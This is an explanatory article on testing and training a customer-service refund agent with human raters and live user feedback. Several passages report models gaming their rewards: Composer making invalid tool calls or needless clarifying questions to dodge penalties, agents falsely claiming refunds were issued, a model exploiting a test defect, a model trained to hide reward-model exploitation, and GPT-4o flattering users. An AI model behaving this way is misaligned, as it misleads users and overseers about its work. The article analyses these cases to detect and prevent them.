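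The size of this effect is in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reward model in the story task never saw the story. The policy saw so little of it that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they supplied the full text and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They retested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study. They accept that the danger exists in principle.

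People who gave the feedback may also assume that it worked. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an agent that moved around a grid, collecting coloured balls and avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, software switched the agent to the ready-made policy that best matched the corrections. Most participants then saw the old and new policies side by side and chose one. When the new policy was worse overall, people who watched both on the grid they had corrected chose the better one only 42.0% of the time, worse than guessing. People who watched a grid where the two policies' scores differed most chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Yet participants rated the demonstration on the corrected grid higher for showing what their feedback had changed.

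Everyone in the study had given feedback, so the study doesn't show that outsiders judge better. The software also had each policy's true score, which a shop does not have. The shop can still show reviewers the cases where the two versions of its agent act most differently, for example where one pays at once and the other asks about the card. It should leave these cases out of the overall win rate, which needs a random sample of tasks.

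### Task success

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends starting the verifier's test set with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, and writing a working solution for each to prove it can be solved. Some tasks should be requests the agent ought to refuse. Tasks the old version already handled go into a separate regression suite, where the pass rate should stay close to 100%.

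The team should run each task several times to check that the agent succeeds consistently. An agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task succeeds three times in a row only 42% of the time, and each failure can affect a customer, such as one waiting for a refund.

Simulated customers make this stage affordable, but the errors they introduce can be hard to spot. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) had people play customers in 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. They picked the tasks evenly from six levels of difficulty, so success with simulated customers averaged 50%. With people in the United States, it averaged 45.2%, but the two averages were close partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with a simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time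 on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated attempts. Some of the first gap may be luck, since tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times in a row tend to go better when repeated, but that kind of luck would not explain the second gap.

A simulator's own quality score may not reveal such problems. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulated users and found that four published evaluation methods each caught at most six. Some overall scores were even higher for simulated users told to accept broken work. Their own method caught all ten, though they designed it in response to these gaps. The shop can check its test in a similar way by running it on a deliberately damaged agent, such as one that promises refunds but never issues them. The test is faulty if the damage doesn't lower the agent's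 score.

### Choosing held-out raters

The raters for the second stage should come from the target population and have had no part in training. For the refund agent, the shop can draw names at random from everyone who contacted support in the last three months, including those who gave up halfway. It then removes anyone who rated training data or helped write the rules. It also excludes staff and contractors, because this stage measures what customers prefer.

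If prepaid customers are few, the shop should invite more of them than their share of all customers, then weight their answers back down to that share in the overall result. It should also record how many people it invited and compare those who accepted with those who didn't, because a payment of 20 dollars will attract some customers more than others.

Each release needs a newly drawn panel of raters. If the shop tries five candidate agents on one panel and ships the winner, that panel's ratings of the winner will be too favourable because they were also used to select it. The shop can use one panel to choose the candidate and a second to confirm the choice. Both panels can use the same blind interface as the training raters.

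### How many comparisons

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the standard formula for the number of independent comparisons:

$$n \approx \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%, and α is the accepted risk of seeing a difference that isn't there. The power, 1 − β, is the chance of detecting a real difference. At the 5% level with 80% power, the two *z* values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.84. To detect a 55% win rate, δ is 0.05, so *n* is 7.84/0.01, or about 784 comparisons. Detecting a 60% win rate takes 196 comparisons, while detecting 52% takes 4,900. Airbnb's new reply model won about 64% of decisive comparisons, a difference that a test of about 95 comparisons would normally detect.

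The formula counts only decisive judgements, so the shop needs about 871 comparisons if a tenth of them end in a tie. Lee suggests estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. That is risky for small differences, because a pilot of 50 has a margin of error of 14 points. Deciding in advance what size of improvement would matter is safer. Lee also stresses that an inconclusive result is not evidence that the versions are equally good, since the test may have been too small.

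Testing four user groups separately takes four times as many comparisons, or about 3,136. Four tests at the 5% level also have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm if they are independent. Holm's correction, which the software library *evalci* (2026) applies, lowers this risk by requiring stronger evidence, but it can raise the number of comparisons needed to about 1,115 per group. The correction makes sense when the shop wants to advertise an improvement for a particular group. When the shop is looking for harm, it may prefer the uncorrected test because missing a problem is worse than raising a false alarm.

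A significant result for one group and an insignificant one for another do not show that the groups differ. Detecting a five-point gap between two groups takes about 1,568 comparisons from each.

### When the same person judges many pairs

All these figures assume independent judgements. Ten judgements from one customer who dislikes long messages are partly the same judgement repeated. The formula for raters who share working conditions applies here too. With *m* judgements per rater, the required total grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where ρ is now the correlation between one person's judgements. With ρ at 0.1, a value chosen for illustration, the 784 become:

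| Judgements per rater | Total judgements | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 784 |
| 5 | 1,098 | 220 |
| 10 | 1,490 | 149 |
| 20 | 2,274 | 114 |
| 50 | 4,626 | 93 |

With fewer than 79 raters, no number of judgements would be enough. Ten raters, for example, could provide no more information than 100 independent comparisons, however long they worked.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) resampled existing ratings to see how many are needed to tell two simulated models apart. In one set of toxicity ratings, the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, and taking the batches into account raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500 on several measures. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three people rated the output of eight systems on 290 items. The usual analysis found a difference between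 the systems with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁶. Treating the three people as a sample of possible raters raised the p-value to 0.76, because they disagreed about which systems were better.

Ten judgements per customer is a reasonable compromise. At ten minutes each and 20 dollars an hour, 1,490 judgements cost about 5,000 dollars, so four groups cost about 20,000. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes a less expensive method in which a model judges every pair, people judge a subsample, and the analysis combines the two. The subsample must include every user group.

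### Results for each user group

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe HUMAINE, the largest study of group differences, in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. They ran it at Prolific, a company that recruits research participants and so has an interest in such studies. The study covered 28 models and recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK, with quotas for 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation within each country. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages to two unnamed chat models at once, then picked a winner or a tie overall and on four specific qualities, such as communication style.

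Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Age divided people most. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. Between the same age groups in the UK, it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models had nearly equal scores, so small differences in opinion could move them several places. But the groups were similar in size, so chance alone doesn't easily explain why age stands out.

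The researchers then adjusted each model's score to the census:

$$\theta^{\text{pop}} = \theta + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \sum_g w_g u_g$$

Here θ is the model's general strength, *u* is the adjustment for group *g*, and *w* is that group's share of the population. The sum runs over the age, ethnic and political groups. Suppose a model's adjustment is +0.3 among young adults, 0 in the middle group and −0.3 among people over 55, and these groups make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population. The age groups then contribute −0.03 to the sum because people over 55 outnumber young adults.

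The adjustment makes the average more representative, but it still doesn't show that older people like the model less. Reweighting also can't correct for traits the study didn't record, such as income. A shop should weight each group by its share of the shop's own customers instead of its share in the census, and publish the group results beside the average.

HUMAINE tested chat models without tools, and 71.5% of its conversations were requests for information. Its method would be hard to use on the refund agent, because a customer's reply to a version that asks for a photo would not fit the conversation with a version that has already paid the refund.

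Seshadri and colleagues found that an agent's results, and not just users' preferences, differed between groups. GPT-4o completed 50.6% of tasks for White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current agents may do better. But because code scored these tasks, the shop should also break down its verifier results by group, in tests with real people.

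### Searching for reward hacking

The team should compare how often habits such as apologies, stock openings and extra lookups appear in the old and new versions of the agent. It should also test the agent on tasks it cannot complete, such as issuing a refund when the refund tool returns an error. An honest agent reports the problem, but one that has learned to score highly with the reward model may say the refund is on its way.

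People also have to read conversations, including successful ones. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an Anthropic engineer who was about to report a large gain in one test. The transcripts showed that the new model tended to limit its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Most of the gain disappeared after he fixed the defect. Failures can also mislead. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. Reading 300 random conversations gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in 1% of conversations.

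People outside the project should do part of the testing. Anthropic once had four teams investigate a model it had trained to exploit a reward model's biases and to hide that it was doing so. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar model that other teams can practise on.

### A limited trial

In the last stage, the shop sends perhaps 5% of new refund requests to the new version, with a cap on each refund and a quick way to switch back. A small trial detects only large increases in the failure rate. If customers normally reopen 10% of cases, detecting a rise to 12% takes about 3,800 conversations with each version.

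A good trial result should not override the earlier stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and launched anyway. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after completing the launch, and has since said it will block a launch over such concerns even when the trial looks good. When the shop's testers have a doubt they can't quantify, the team should delay the release long enough to write a test for it.

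### The release record

A reviewer, such as a shop buying the agent, can ask for one page of facts about the human test. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Who rated | 165 customers, 59 of them with prepaid cards; none took part in training |
| How many judgements | 1,650, of which 160 were ties |
| How recruited | Random draw from three months of support contacts; 610 invited; 20 dollars an hour |
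| Agreement | Two customers made the same choice on 66% of 200 shared pairs |
| Overall result | New version won 56% of decisive comparisons, ± 3.4 points |
| Results by group | Prepaid 49% ± 6; other customers 60% ± 4 |
| Known gaps | English only; no refunds above 200 dollars; few customers who had abandoned a complaint |

The margins should allow for repeated judgements, as these do with ρ at 0.1. The agreement figure should not be a correlation, because correlations ignore whether one rater scores everything higher than another. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, the correlations between raters were about 0.17, which the researchers first read as low but positive agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which penalises such differences, was 0.014, indicating almost no agreement.

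In this example the overall result passes, but the win rate among prepaid customers could be from 43% to 55%. The shop could release the new version to everyone else and keep the old one for prepaid customers while it collects about 880 more decisive judgements from them.

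## Learning from users after release

Once the refund agent is serving customers, the developer can collect their reactions every day without using raters' time. Customers rate replies, correct the agent, repeat themselves or leave. Several companies now train on such reactions. This is RLHF only in the loose sense, because most of these users are trying to get a refund or a working program, not to judge the agent, and the developer infers a judgement from what they do.

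### From behaviour to reward

Code can score some events directly, for example by giving 1 point when a customer buys a recommended kettle. For a written reply such as "no, the other order", a language model has to infer from the conversation whether the customer was unhappy with the agent's last step.

Either way, the inference can be wrong. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained Tencent's code-completion tool on the code that developers finally left in their files. Such code looks like strong evidence because the developer has to answer for it, but they warn that it may be a temporary "compromise", such as a quick hack.

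| Signal | Usual reading | What else it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up | The reply was good | The reply flattered the customer, or the rules happened to allow the refund |
| Correction | The agent made a mistake | The customer left out a detail or had a change of mind |
| Same request again | The first answer failed | The customer missed the reply, or wants a second refund |
| Edit kept | The code works | Nobody has read it yet, or a deadline left no time to fix it |
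| Purchase | The recommendation suited the customer | The customer had already decided, or will return the item next week |
| No further message | The customer got what they wanted | The customer gave up |

Ratings are a particular problem for the refund agent because customers rate the outcome along with the service. Suppose 80% of customers who receive a refund give a thumbs up, but only 20% of those refused one under the rules do. Paying a forbidden refund then raises the chance of a thumbs up by 60 percentage points, far more than a kinder explanation is likely to. The shop should therefore keep its code checks as a gate and compare ratings only between customers with the same outcome.

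### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a coding tool with its own model, Composer, which edits developers' files and runs commands. Companies usually train such models on simulated coding tasks. A simulation can copy a developer's computer quite well, but it is much harder to copy the developer, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out. In March 2026 they described a loop that trains on real sessions:

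1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of Composer.
2. A data pipeline turns these responses, drawn from billions of tokens of use, into rewards.
3. The trainer adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version on its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases the new version to people who use Auto, the setting that picks a model for them.

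One round takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version that Cursor is about to update. This avoids most of the problems with stale data. Jackson and colleagues add that older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation. The signal is still noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress.

They report that in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users, the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the code rose by 2.28% with the improved Composer 1.5. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency (the delay before a response) fell by 10.3%.

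The changes are encouraging but small, and Cursor does not give the starting rates, the number of users or the margins of error. If users had kept 80% of edits before, a relative rise of 2.28% would raise that to 81.8%. Some of the fall in complaints may be due to faster responses. Cursor probably also used kept edits and complaints as rewards. If so, the test confirms that the training loop can improve the measures it rewards among real users, but it is weaker evidence that the code improved.

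### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards during this loop. One took advantage of Cursor's initial practice of discarding any example with an invalid tool call. On tasks where it was likely to fail, Composer learned to make an invalid call and so avoid the penalty.

Discarding examples with broken tool calls gives the policy an incentive to make them. Suppose the policy solves a hard task 20% of the time, with a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure. A genuine attempt averages −0.6, while a discarded example counts for nothing. Training keeps making failed attempts less likely but never does the same for broken calls, so their share gradually grows. Cursor fixed this by keeping broken calls as negative examples. If each receives −1, a genuine attempt is again the better choice. Discarding is still right for infrastructure failures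 such as a crashed server.

The other flaw was that Composer could avoid the penalty for bad edits by making no edits. It began to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never favored editing over asking, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate was stable. It has not published the new formula.

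A team could fix this flaw by giving each question the reward of the edit that follows it, minus a small penalty for taking the user's time. Suppose an edit on an ambiguous request would earn −0.2 on average, but 0.8 if the user first answered a question. With a penalty of 0.1, asking earns 0.7, which is better than editing immediately. On a clear request, the edit would earn 0.8 without a question, so asking would lower the reward to 0.7. The same rule would favour the refund agent's question about a prepaid card and discourage a third request for the photo.

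Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with, because users with work to do will object, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score. Their examples give this argument only limited support. The pipeline discarded the broken calls before any user's objection could count, and Cursor found the needless questions by monitoring the edit rate. The argument also assumes that users can recognise bad work and dislike it.

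### Cursor's later reports

The live loop is one part of a larger training process. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published the same month, describes large-scale reinforcement learning on coding problems that imitate users' tasks, carried out in the same software that runs the released model.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes a way of correcting individual mistakes with written hints, but does not mention the live loop. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, then makes hundreds of valid calls and finishes the task, the final reward barely reflects the error. Cursor therefore inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the bad call and measures how it changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model towards the changed probabilities without the reminder.

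Simulated training also produced reward hacks. In one kind of task, Cursor's software deleted a feature from a program and Composer 2.5 had to rebuild it. The model once worked out a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file.

In July 2026, Cursor reported that it had trained Grok 4.5 jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. According to Cursor (2026), SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August.

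For a later model, Grok 4.7, Cursor weighted reinforcement learning towards problems that take many hours. Users usually reacted within an hour when Composer suggested an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on long background tasks to be rarer but clearer, because the user judges a finished result. If the user comes back the next day, a five-hour cycle will end before the feedback arrives, so developers would have to lengthen the cycle or leave those tasks out.

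### Purchases and remarks at JD.com

A shop gets far less feedback from each customer than Cursor gets from a developer who works in its editor all day. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) combine two kinds of feedback. They worked with logs from Jingyan, the shopping agent of the Chinese retailer JD.com, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a method they call LOFA.

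LOFA starts with purchases. The researchers took 7,001 conversations that ended in one. In each, the policy writes a reply and a ranked list of products, and its reward depends on the position *k* of the product that the customer bought:

$$R = \frac{1}{\log_2(1+k)}$$

A list earns a reward of 1 if the product is in first place, 0.63 if it is second and 0.29 if it is tenth. A list without the product earns 0, and a badly formatted answer earns −1. GRPO then compares five attempts at the same conversation.

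The next stage uses customers' remarks and does not require a purchase. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general language model, sorted 8,249 reactions into four types based on what each customer wrote next. In 66% of them, the customer stated a requirement that the agent could have inferred. Another 24% rejected the suggestions without saying why, 8% pointed out a mistake, and 2% compared products.

The model learns from a customer's remark by acting as both teacher and student. The teacher's input includes the old reply, the customer's reaction and an explanation of what went wrong, while the student's input is limited to what would be available in a live conversation. The student generates a new reply, and training moves its probability for each token towards the teacher's. A single remark such as "only ones that can be delivered today" can therefore correct a whole reply, whereas a plain score would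 only mark it as bad.

| Training | Bought product ranked first | Bought product in the top ten | Reply resolved the customer's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Purchases | 41.1% | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| Remarks | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then remarks | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60.2% |

The model learns what to recommend from customers' purchases and how to answer from their remarks. The researchers tested both signals on held-out logs, so the effect on live customers is unknown.

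The last column also depends on DeepSeek-V3.2, which judged the replies after sorting the remarks, and one published example is a reason for caution about its judgments. A customer wanted an outfit that could arrive the same day, and the original agent offered sets from NASA Marvel and Playboy that would arrive the next day. The trained model offered sets from the same two brands with a note about 30-minute express delivery, and the judge counted the objection as resolved. If these were the same products, the reply sounded better without solving the problem. A shop that uses this method should check delivery promises against its records.

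### Replies as scores and hints

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to OpenClaw, a personal agent that runs on the user's own device. The model runs on a server, which collects the conversations and trains the model while it continues to answer requests.

A judge model reads each of the agent's actions along with what came next, usually the user's reply or the result of a tool call. It votes +1, 0 or −1 several times, and the majority becomes the reward. If the reply also contains a usable correction, the judge condenses it into a short hint. For example, "You should have checked the file first" gives both a score and a hint, while "Thanks, looks good" gives only a score. As in LOFA, the same model with the hint in its prompt serves as the teacher. The training loss adds the reward term and the teacher term, so every scored turn contributes and turns with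 hints contribute more.

Hints can also destabilise training, because a vague one may push the teacher towards words the student would hardly ever use. OpenClaw-RL therefore compares several candidate hints and keeps the one that makes the teacher's likely next tokens overlap most with the student's. It also caps a hint's effect on any token's probability at a factor of about 2.7. In a test with a 32-billion-parameter model, users needed an average of 12.4 sessions with the highest-overlap hints, 16.1 with randomly chosen hints and 15.8 with scores alone, so random hints gave no benefit over scores.

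In these tests, a language model simulated three users in place of human participants. The users' tasks came from a set of school mathematics problems. A student wanted homework answers without signs of AI, such as bold text. A teaching assistant wanted grading notes of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm comments. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to meet the user's preference three times in a row.

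| Method | One model for all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0, a memory tool that leaves the model unchanged | 14.5 | 15.1 |

When each user had a separate model, training was no faster than memory, so written notes like those PAHF keeps are the simpler choice for one person. Training was faster only when the three users shared a model. These users also asked for different kinds of work, so their preferences never conflicted, though those of real customers can.

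The simulated users also asked for a revision whenever the agent's reply was inadequate. A real customer may close the window instead, leaving OpenClaw-RL with no follow-up message to learn from.

### When users reward flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users. This is the best-documented case of training on users' ratings going wrong, although it involved a chat model rather than an agent. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI found these ratings useful in general, because a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them.

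OpenAI's assessment was that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 1.0 on the main reward and a flattering one scores 0.6. Two new signals, each weighted 0.5, both give the frank reply 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9. The frank reply still scores higher if only one signal is added, by 1.2 to 1.05, but adding both puts the flattering reply ahead by 1.5 to 1.4.

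OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs data, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed to the flattery. The company also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made the flattery worse in some cases. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

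The trial before the launch missed the problem because it relied on similar signals, namely ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. For the refund agent, the equivalent of flattery is a confident promise that the money will arrive tomorrow, which pleases the customer at first but angers them when the money doesn't arrive. The shop should therefore wait until the payment is due before it counts a conversation as a success.

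Rapid releases make such a mistake worse. OpenAI needed about two days of monitoring after the launch to recognise the faulty behaviour, and the full rollback took about another day. Cursor's loop could release nine new versions in two days, each trained on users' reactions to the one before.

### Who supplies the signal

User feedback solves one problem of a narrow rater pool, because the people judging the agent are now its users, though the feedback still comes from only some of them.

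Heavy users have the most influence on feedback collected after release. If 100 developers each produce 50 signals a week and 900 others each produce two, the heavy users are 10% of the people but supply 74% of the signals, and the effective number of users is only 182. Ratings also over-represent customers who are in the habit of giving them.

Training on purchases is more selective because each conversation in LOFA's purchase stage must end with a sale, so a customer who found nothing suitable has no influence on the ranking. The remark stage includes some unsuccessful conversations, but unevenly. The method discards a turn if the customer changes the subject or abandons the search. In the example about same-day delivery, however, it treated silence without a purchase as a rejection, which is a judgment call because the meaning of silence cannot be determined from the logs alone.

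The selection can also reinforce itself. Suppose 600 of a shop's visitors want quick delivery and 400 want the lowest price. The current agent suits the first group better, and 30% of them buy, compared with 5% of the second. The training data then contain 180 purchases from the first group and 20 from the second, so the second group makes up 40% of visitors but 10% of the data. If the retrained agent serves that group slightly worse, fewer of them will buy, and their share of the next round of data will be smaller still.

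The shop can weight each purchase by one divided by its group's purchase rate. This restores the balance of 600 to 400, but the 200 purchases then carry only as much information as 100 equally weighted ones. The 20 bargain hunters who bought may also not represent the 380 who left, since those 380 presumably had a reason for leaving.

People who are affected by an agent but do not use it provide no feedback. For example, OpenClaw-RL simulates a student whose agent succeeds when the homework no longer looks machine-written, which misleads the teacher. Likewise, a developer may keep an edit that a colleague has to repair a month later. Feedback from the student or the developer will not reveal these harms.

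Training a model on data from a narrow group of users can also improve it for people outside that group. Dong and colleagues trained Tencent's coding tool on 50,000 samples of finished code from the company's own cloud developers, more than 10,000 of whom used it each day. They used supervised fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning. Over five months, the share of suggestions that these developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Users outside the company accepted 37.6% of the new model's suggestions, compared with 25.0% for the earlier model.

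The share of code that came from the tool also rose among outside users, from 36.1% to 40.6%, which is a useful check because a tool can raise its acceptance rate by making fewer suggestions. Companies evidently differ little in what makes a line of code useful, but they may differ more in how to treat an angry customer. The method also gives less weight to unusual edits, which reduces noise but could underweight the preferences of developers with unusual needs.

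### Safeguards for the refund agent

A shop should first check whether it has enough feedback to train on. If it handles 1,000 refund conversations a week and users rate 5% of them, it gets 50 ratings a week, and their average has a margin of error of up to 14 points. That is too few ratings for a training loop like Cursor's. The shop will gain more by using complaints and corrections to choose which conversations its raters read and which failures become new test tasks.

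The shop should separately sample customers who give no feedback. If 5% of customers give a rating and 80% of those are positive, the true share of satisfied customers could be anywhere from 4% to 99%. Suppose the shop contacts 400 of the silent customers at random, half of them answer, and 60% of those are satisfied. Ignoring sampling error, the range narrows to between 33% and 80%. It is still wide because half of the sample didn't answer, so the shop should pay people to answer and follow up with those who don't. Raters can read a random selection of the remaining conversations, and the shop can check its records for customers who complained again or never came back.

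A limit on each user's weight is easy to add. If the shop in the example with 100 heavy users counted at most five signals per person each week, the heavy users' share would fall from 74% to 22%, and the effective number of users would rise from 182 to 867. The cap would discard 4,500 signals, most of which repeated the same people's opinions. It should apply to a person across all their accounts where the shop can link them, because otherwise someone who wants more lenient refunds could use several accounts to vote many times.

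Every update should also go through the acceptance tests, and the shop should compare it with both the previous version and the one it originally released. If each of 20 updates makes the agent worse for prepaid customers by 0.3 points, no single comparison between successive versions is likely to detect the decline, but the total loss would reach 6 points in about four days with an update every five hours. Keeping a small random group of customers on the original version lets the shop detect slow changes, including changes in how often people return to the shop. The team should list every kind of ending, such as a question, a handover to staff or a malformed call, and check what reward each one gets. Both of Cursor's hacks began with an outcome that its reward did not cover.

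Users' consent needs to control what the software collects. Huxiu's *SpaceX开源Grok Build，此前因上传完整代码仓库引发隐私争议* (2026) reports that researchers found Grok Build, a coding agent from SpaceX's AI division, uploading whole code repositories, including their history, even when users had switched off the setting for improving the model. In one test, it sent 5.1 gigabytes for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. The company turned off the uploads on the server side, and Elon Musk promised to delete the data, but outsiders could not verify the deletion. A new privacy command controlled only how long the company kept data and did not stop the tool from sending it.

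This was a separate product from Cursor, although Smith (2026) reports in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that Cursor has since taken over the name. Around the time of the purchase, Cursor employees looked into whether customers' confidential data had gone to the company's new owner, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*.

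The refund agent should ask for permission to use the conversation separately from the refund, so that nobody has to agree in order to get their money. The shop should store the answer with each conversation, so that a later buyer or partner cannot use the data for something else by mistake. It should also remove details about other people, such as a flatmate's address, because the customer cannot consent for them. Customers who agree may differ from those who refuse. The shop can check this by comparing how often the two groups receive refunds, reopen cases and use prepaid cards, using records it has to keep anyway.
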